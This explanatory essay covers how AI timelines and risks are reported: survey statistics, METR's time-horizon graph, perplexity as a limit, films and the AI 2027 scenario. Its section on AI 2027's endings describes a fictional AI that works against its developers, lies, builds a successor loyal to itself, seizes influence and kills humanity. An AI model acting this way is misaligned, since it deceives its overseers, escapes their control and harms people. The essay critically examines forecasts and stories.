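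Hou and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of a single sitting. Years of headlines about machines that think and want things might have an effect that half an hour of reading does not, and most participants had already used chatbots and probably arrived with settled impressions. The Doomsday result also can't separate the effect of content from that of wording, because the study had no version of those articles without the human-like language. Nor did the study compare an account of a malicious superintelligence with the same account of an indifferent one, so the case for writing "indifferent" when explaining an intelligence explosion rests for now on its being more accurate.

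## Reporting dates and probabilities

People who understand how an intelligence explosion would work usually ask next when it will happen and how likely it is. A complete forecast includes an event, a date, a probability and the conditions the forecaster assumes. An example is "If science continues without disruption, there is a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047." Headline writers tend to shorten this to "AI will outperform humans by 2047", which drops the condition and turns an even chance into a certainty.

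Forecasters themselves often leave out parts of their forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes alarmed statements from late 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Kokotajlo leads the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking personally, and Cotra works at METR.

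| | Event | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | None; "it seems like" it will happen | None |
| Christiano | A disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of the government | Within six months | "A reasonable chance" | None |
| Cotra | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year | None | That one takes some of the evidence at face value ("naively") |

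Cotra also expects that AI systems could easily overpower human civilisation if they go through the feedback loop. Leaving out the "if" turns this into a prediction that they will. Mother Jones reports that Christiano's six-month timeline is an outlier, and that even in the AI safety community most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Much of the alarm followed METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in the report, so it is hard for outsiders to check the forecasts that rest on it.

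### Median, mean and most likely year

Even a complete forecast can yield several different dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2030, 15% in 2035, 15% in 2040, 20% in 2060 and 20% in 2100.

The mode, or most likely year, is 2030. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2040, because the probabilities of the first two dates add up to only 45%. The mean, the average of all the dates weighted by their probabilities, is 2052. A journalist could therefore report this forecast as "AGI most likely in 2030" or "AGI expected in 2052", and both numbers would be correct.

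The mean is also sensitive to remote possibilities. If the forecaster changes 2100 to 2300, the mean rises to 2092, while the other two don't change. If the forecaster replaces 2100 with "never", the mean no longer exists, but the median is still 2040. The median is therefore the safest single year to report, provided the audience is told that it marks an even chance. In this example, there is still a 40% chance that AGI comes later than 2040.

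### What AI researchers answered

The best-known numbers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047. In a similar survey by the same group a year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

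Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and the 50% date was 2047. When they asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Most of the 69-year difference therefore seems to come from the wording. A reporter who quotes either year without naming the event is choosing between two answers that can hardly both be right.

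In the same survey, one group of 1,321 participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can pull the mean this far above the median. For example, the invented answers 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 14, 40 and 80% also have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, but only two of them are above the mean. "Researchers see a one-in-six chance of extinction" would misdescribe such a group, because most of its members think the risk is far smaller. "Researchers see a 5% chance" would leave out the worried minority. Both versions also omit disempowerment, which the question included.

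Other participants answered a version that named a cause, human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the narrower question should have received the lower answer. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable when they can picture how it happens. A third version added "within the next 100 years", and its median was again 5%.

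The choice of respondents affects the results even more than the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the 5% question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject, which probably explains much of the difference. They also ticked a range instead of writing a number, the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development to the question, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

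Experts still disagree on these questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts with two well-known researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. People in the field call this number "P(doom)", and they often cite it without giving a date or defining doom. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Someone can therefore be an expert on building AI without having considered the arguments behind P(doom) estimates.

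A much smaller, more recent set of figures comes from *How do you measure an AI boom?*, published by The Indian Express in April 2026. A reporter asked researchers at METR how likely an intelligence explosion was to start that year, and their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. These few researchers work in one office and study exactly this question, yet their highest estimate was more than ten times their lowest.

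### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can fix the year and ask for the probability, or fix the probability and ask for the year. Grace and colleagues did both, and people who gave probabilities tended to imply later dates. The effect is easier to see in a second survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about the arrival of AI with subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view.

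Forecasts depended on whether the question specified a year or a probability. Researchers asked for the probability by 2100 gave a median of 70%, while those asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2100. The public's answers differed more, with a 60% chance by 2100 in one version of the question and a 90% chance by 2075 in the other.

This is partly because participants who had to name a year could not answer "never". Someone who sees more than a 10% chance that AI will never have experiences cannot truthfully name a year by which the chance that it will reaches 90%. In a separate question, the researchers gave "never" a median probability of 10% and a mean of 29%.

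Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the midpoints for the two versions (p = 0.88). The wording may therefore matter less for the middle of a forecast than for its far end, which is where confident phrases such as "almost certainly this century" come from. The choice between median and mean still matters in the middle, since researchers' median year for a 50% chance was 2050 and their mean was 2101.

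### How METR builds its time horizon

Since 2025, METR's graph of time horizons has shaped public expectations more than any survey. The Indian Express reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors became obsessed with it, and that some people say, with only slight exaggeration, that it is holding up the global stock market.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff produce a point on the graph. They hire professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a range of self-contained tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks they have no reliable time and use an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

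P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and b is 1. The agent then succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 27 hours, 80% of the time at tasks that take 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time at tasks that take 16 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require far more tasks, so the 16-minute figure only illustrates how quickly the task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

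A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length may succeed at some of them on every attempt and fail at others on every attempt. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, handled tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

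METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Calculating from the starting point gives a longer doubling time than 3.6 months. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours some 20 months later. Going from 1 to 27 takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, doublings, and 20 divided by 4.75 is 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from one hour, it would have reached about 47 hours.

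The discrepancy arises because the reader has used two points, while METR fits a trend to a series of models, and a fitted line need not pass through the first or last point. Both points are also uncertain, and they come from different sets of tasks. The same calculation gives 3.5 months if the true horizon of the newest models is 54 hours, and 5.3 months if it is 13.5 hours. Starting from 50 minutes, which is closer to METR's original estimate, gives 4.0 months.

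Errors of a factor of two are quite normal for this measure. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main designers, reminded readers that the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for the next model in the series ran from 5 to 66 hours. That model could solve some of the hardest tasks, so the tests did little to establish the upper limit of its ability. In March, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in total, none longer than 30 hours.

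The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR has overestimated all its human times by the same factor, correcting the error would lower every horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. Single horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One possible error remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it has underestimated how long those tasks take, and correcting that would change the doubling time.

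The doubling time depends on where the series starts. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it calculated 196 days for the period since 2019 but 131 days since 2023. The newest figure, 3.6 months (about 110 days), continues the shortening that an intelligence explosion would require, but it also comes from a new set of tasks.

These differences matter a great deal when someone extends the line. Kwa mentions a projection from the original trend that the horizon would reach a month of working time, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach that length by September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or by mid-2028 if the doubling time returned to seven months. Kwa warns against reading much into such lengths, since real projects that take months nearly always involve working with other people, and none of METR's tasks do. He also reports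 that the forecasting model of Kokotajlo's group can shift the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 depending on one poorly known setting, which controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes.

### How people misread the graph

The hours on the graph are the time a person would need for a task, and the AI is typically several times faster. The most common mistake is to think that they measure how long an AI system can work by itself. The Indian Express makes this mistake when it describes the question behind the graph as how long agents could work before getting stuck. The article also refers to tasks that agents complete "reliably", though they fail at half of them. It is otherwise careful, and tells readers that the graph does not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

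Other retellings leave out what was measured. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told listeners that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. That figure refers to the length of certain software tasks AI can complete, and nobody has shown that a two-hour task takes twice the ability of a one-hour task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original graph's doubling time as four months instead of seven, which hides almost all of the recent acceleration.

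Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that people were also treating METR's graph as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although it covered only software work. METR's follow-up research supports the objection. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

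In May 2026, METR published a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success for an early version of Claude Mythos, and alarmed posts spread across Twitter. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that 50% is a low bar and that the model had come close to exhausting METR's tasks only at that level. If 80% or 95% success were required, he argued, it would still fall short on many tasks. Marcus is right about reliability, but that does not affect the trend, because METR finds very similar growth at 50% and 80%.

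In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the graph. Scoring is automatic for every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also considers the human comparison group far too small and biased. The recalculations described above largely answer the objection to the comparison group with respect to the doubling time. They do not answer the objection that the tasks are unrealistic, since no analysis of the same tasks could.

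OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

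Naam is clearly right about the size of the gap. A curve like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's two October figures using the midpoint of each range, puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of 27 hours. The two March figures give about 50 minutes, so the horizon would have doubled roughly every five months, which is slower than METR's trend but not drastically. This estimate is rough because each curve rests on only two points. Naam's claim about slow growth also concerns 80% success, where OpenAI's progress may well have been weaker.

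METR's newest tests support the same conclusion. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A cautious reporter can still use the graph, with a sentence such as "the best public AI models now succeed about half the time at well-defined software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours".

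### Perplexity as a limit on AI

METR's measure became popular because anyone can picture a day's work. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. To measure models against these limits, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended perplexity, which is much harder to explain than METR's measure.

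Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it typically gives the token that actually follows a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing blindly between four equally likely options. In general, for a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

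Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the proposal but raises two problems. One is that companies split text into tokens differently. If one model has a perplexity of 8 on a text of 100 tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well but splits it into 80 longer tokens has a perplexity of about 13.5. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but differences in training data and test texts would remain.

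The other, more serious problem is that OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much of what makes models useful comes from later training. Zvi notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to Lee's figures. A limit based on perplexity would hardly have reflected that change, though it would have reflected the most recent one, since perplexity has improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

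Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This follows from Zvi's second point, because such improvements would not count towards the limit.

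A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power, since much of the recent progress comes from getting more out of the same computers. This argument is reasonable, and perplexity might work as one of several measures. Its drawback for the public is that no particular value corresponds to a danger anyone can name. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

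### How earlier dates have fared

The oldest predicted date in this tradition has already passed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would turn into "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Good's and Vinge's main dates have also passed, though Vinge's wider range extends to 2030.

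These failures give good reason to distrust a smooth curve extended over several decades, but they don't show that forecasters always expect too much too soon. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys moved their 50% date 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), participants gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. None of those dates has arrived, so nobody can judge the accuracy of these forecasts yet.

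Short-term forecasts with a range are easier to judge. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. By November the longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, close to the original median. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but the January forecast looks better than Cotra thought in March. Readers can make this comparison only because Cotra had published the event, the date and the range.

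### Words or numbers

Many forecasters avoid numbers and write "likely" or "a real possibility". Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described the problem with this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months is open to at least as wide a range of interpretations.

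Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns a numerical range to each of its probability words. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared next to the word.

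Admitting uncertainty may reduce an audience's trust less than communicators sometimes fear. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. Their figures concerned present facts such as unemployment, and people may be more suspicious of a forecast about superintelligence. Still, communicators can report the main result of the 2023 survey in one sentence without dropping its numbers. At least half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI at 5% or less, and the average was 16% because a minority put it much higher.

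## Telling the future as a story: films, fiction and scenarios

A probability gives people nothing to picture. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, merely naming a cause doubled the median estimated probability of a catastrophe. Stories go much further by putting events in causal order, adding concrete detail and giving the audience people to follow. Most listeners would agree that competition may lead companies to ignore warnings, and then forget the point. A scene in which a frightened committee reads the warnings and votes 6–4 to carry on is easier to remember and to dispute.

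A story follows a single future and seldom indicates how likely that future is. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Every added detail lowers this figure, even if it makes the story more convincing. But a low probability for one story doesn't show that its main event is unlikely, because other sequences may lead to the same event. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true but thinks it is still worth working out specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

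### Fiction, games and role-play

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews the tools people use to explore what AI might bring, from Hollywood films to expert surveys. Those that tell or act out a story differ a good deal in how realistic they are and what they are good for.

| Tool | Realism | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and films | From carefully researched to fantastical, with a pull towards extremes | Widening the imagination | The story has to entertain, and few people hold its makers to account for errors |
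| Video games | Much like fiction; few draw on recent AI research | Letting players try out alternatives | A small budget limits what the game can represent |
| Role-play | As good as the expertise in the room | Letting people with different interests explore a future together | Gaps in the group's knowledge can derail the session |
| Workshops for experts and the public | Informed by experts | Giving policy some legitimacy | Experts and officials rarely have the time, and newcomers need a lot of preparation |

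Avin calls fiction "overly abundant" and considers realistic role-play the most neglected tool. The survey led to a role-playing exercise called *Intelligence Rising*.

Role-play has an advantage over a written story because the players can refuse to follow the plot. An author can make a president ignore a warning because the story needs it, but a player in the same role may do something else, and the organisers then have to work out what would follow. However, role-play reaches only the few people in the room, while a film can reach millions.

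### The Terminator and The Matrix

In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and builds machines in human form to hunt down the survivors. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulated world and draw energy from their bodies. Both films give the machines bodies and motives, and show a war that a small band of rebels might win. Researchers tend to reject these images because most worry about systems that are indifferent to people, and because the systems they study usually have no bodies.

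Avin gives four reasons why fiction is an unreliable guide. The first is that it has to entertain, especially when a film costs a great deal to make, and extremes entertain better than complexity. The second is that intelligence is hard to show without a body, so fiction features robots more than algorithms and computer networks. The third is that a few popular works get most of the attention, although science fiction contains many unusual voices. The fourth is that audiences and critics judge a film as a film, and hardly anyone blames its makers for a misleading picture of the future. Avin concedes that experts who try to predict the future have a poor record too.

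Avin does not measure how much films have changed people's beliefs. The complaint is also slightly unfair to *The Terminator*. Audiences remember the robots, but the trouble starts when people entrust their weapons to a computer system they cannot control. Something similar happens in *AI 2027*.

Avin mentions novels such as Isaac Asimov's robot stories and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* series only as examples, and has more praise for some recent games. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player plays the machine in Bostrom's paperclip story. *The Red Strings Club* includes conversations with the player about machine ethics. Avin also helped make an add-on for the strategy game *Civilization V*. In the add-on, a world leader can gain an advantage from AI but risks creating a superintelligence that destroys everyone. It includes the competitive pressure that both films leave out, and the player has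 to decide how much risk to accept.

### Fiction inside the field

Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that fiction misleads experts as well as audiences. Grba points out that generations of scientists and engineers have taken ideas from writers such as Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and William Gibson, and that some college courses use science fiction to teach AI. Fiction makes certain ideas attractive whether or not they are valid, and so draws attention away from alternatives. In Grba's view, these ideas then return as predictions about superintelligence and extinction, backed by academic institutes and technology companies.

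Fiction has plausibly influenced researchers, since Vinge wrote it too, but an idea from a novel can still be true. Grba also defines the singularity as a benevolent merger of human and machine intelligence, which fits Kurzweil's view but not that of Vinge, who expected the human era to end.

Grba is more persuasive about a gap in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world, but Grba reads him as treating the possibility of such a program as "obviously plausible" without explaining how it would come about. Forecasters need to give that explanation, even though storytellers can leave it out.

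Fiction may also affect AI systems directly, because it is part of the text they learn from. The *AI 2027* team thinks this explains why science-fiction clichés sometimes turn up in the behaviour of real systems.

Grout (2018), in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)*, proposes judging novelists and professional futurists alike by how many of their predictions came true, how many failed, how many developments they missed and what reasons they gave. *Star Trek* (1966) did well with voice-controlled computers and portable communicators. Its faster-than-light travel and moneyless society have not arrived, and it seems to have missed the internet. Grout finds no work more than two or three decades old that portrays the present accurately in most respects, and attributes this to technologies affecting one another in ways that are hard to foresee.

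By this standard, the usual evidence for Kokotajlo's skill as a forecaster is incomplete. In August 2021 he wrote a scenario about the years up to 2026. The *AI 2027* website lists four successes from it: models that reason step by step, extra computing power used for answering, export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. It adds that the scenario "got many things wrong" but doesn't list them. The successes are impressive for a forecast made more than a year before ChatGPT, but readers can't compare them with the failures.

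### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online in April 2025, is a scenario in which an American company automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger, and their co-author Eli Lifland has an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

The team started from the present, wrote the first few months of the story, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. This process combines several of Avin's tools, although readers see only the finished story.

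Alexander rewrote the AI 2027 scenario to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in an interview that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas the scenario is the team's best guess at what will happen. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that expresses the almost religious expectations of people around the AI companies. The two readings are compatible, since someone can sincerely predict an event and also describe it in the way most likely to persuade.

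The team named the company in the story OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain uses its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research, and the team expresses the speedup as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 4, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in four weeks without them.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best programmer's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
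| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

This puts numbers on Good's loop, and the website also describes some of the loop's limits. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a certain model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before diminishing returns set in. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the team thinks account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which still grows at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

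The website puts explanations like these in boxes that readers have to open. One box contains a warning that the forecast is much less certain after 2026, and that the developments of 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. A year in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Someone who reads only the story sees a new month at the head of each chapter but no range of possible dates.

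### Two endings and two votes

In the scenario "AI 2027", researchers at a fictional company called OpenBrain find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their latest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower tells the newspapers. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the reader chooses an ending.

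In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving excellent advice and lobbying well. The team avoided a machine that can talk anyone into anything because they expected readers to find it hard to believe. They argue that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Medicines improve and the economy booms. Once there are enough robots to run industry, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. Unlike the films, the story has hardly any war for people to win.

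In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and goes back to systems that reason in readable English. These systems help build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of people with enough power to end democracy. The team leaves open whether the committee would give up that power.

Only two members need to change their votes for humanity to survive, which makes for a good plot and may be a fair point about how much can depend on a few people. The layout also makes the two endings look equally likely, though the scenario doesn't give a probability for either. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They found it harder to write and say it relies on optimistic technical assumptions.

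The website states that neither ending is a recommendation, but the team's later work does make one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), an essay published in July 2026 proposes that the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, so that the step to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of one year.

### Who read it

The team reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions, while stressing that nobody can predict the future. Podcasts and online videos spread the story further, and one YouTube version drew millions of views.

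Each shorter version has less room for the boxes and footnotes. The *AI 2027* website has its own one-page summary and a video. The written summary tells the plot in the present tense ("OpenBrain automates coding"). Some of the takeaways below it are more cautious and begin with phrases such as "By 2027, we may".

Interviews let the team express the uncertainty that the story leaves out. When the host of the Lawfare podcast asked what future people can expect, Kokotajlo answered that the scenario was only one of many possible futures. He said it was the one that seemed most likely to the team, but the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. With unlimited time, he said, they would have written a range of scenarios. They have since added one, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors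 only a month behind. Reading both scenarios makes it easier to tell which parts of the story depend on a single company being far ahead.

### The models behind the dates

The team published several technical supplements with the story. The one on timelines used two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend in time horizons. The other started from AI scores on a set of research tasks and added the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. The methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's personal median was 2030, because he gave some weight to the possibility that the models were wrong or left something out.

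In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model and its code. One objection concerned a version of the time-horizon method in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, all the doublings together take five years, because 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point whether it started at one minute or one hour, so the date depends largely on the assumption about shrinking doubling times and hardly at all on the measured ability of current AI.

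This is a serious objection to the model, but not to the possibility of an intelligence explosion, since nobody knows whether doublings will keep getting shorter. The objection is also a reason not to assume that many of the more than 100 people who gave the team comments checked the calculations. According to a comment under the critique, the sceptic Gary Marcus received the full draft with all the background research but read only parts of it.

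The team corrected the model. By July 2025, partly because of the corrections, Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033. In December the team published a new model, which mainly forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up. It still depends heavily on how quickly successive doublings get easier, the uncertain parameter that Kwa warned about.

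### What "2027" meant

Lifland told AXRP that the timeline in *AI 2027* was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By the time of publication, neither of them had a median as early as 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for the arrival of AGI over the years.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
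| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's team explain in a footnote that the scenario shows "something like our mode", the most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The foreword to the PDF edition says that much of the scenario is guesswork but doesn't mention the difference between the mode and the medians. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note explaining the difference to the foreword on the *AI 2027* website.

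Several newspapers and magazines nevertheless treated the title as a firm prediction. When the new model appeared, *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The headline also misstates the story, in which people are still alive and mostly cheerful in mid-2028. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The *Guardian* was more careful and wrote "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

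The team accuses *Inc*, the *Mirror* and the *Guardian* of implying that it had been confident about 2027. It also says several outlets, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the year it had once considered most likely with new figures of a different kind. The delay is almost three and a half years if measured from the middle of 2027 to December 2030, but Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about two and a half years. Some articles also credited Kokotajlo with a date that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

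The *Guardian* was right that Kokotajlo had moved the date back. The team admits that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The team wrote to each publication, but according to a comment under the same post, only one replied, and it denied any error.

The articles were about a fairly small change. Lifland's median moved back by four years, after moving 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported slightly shorter timelines, and by late 2026 Kokotajlo thought that an intelligence explosion in 2027 seemed likely. Readers who had seen only the headlines about a delay would have missed this. The update also mentions a new publication by the team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose title contains another year that people could misread.

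### Stories about the reader's own life

*AI 2027* gives every reader the same characters, most of them executives and officials. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories in which the reader is the main character. Their two experiments were about science funding and satellite security, so they show what personal stories can do for a distant risk, but not whether stories about superintelligence would have the same effect.

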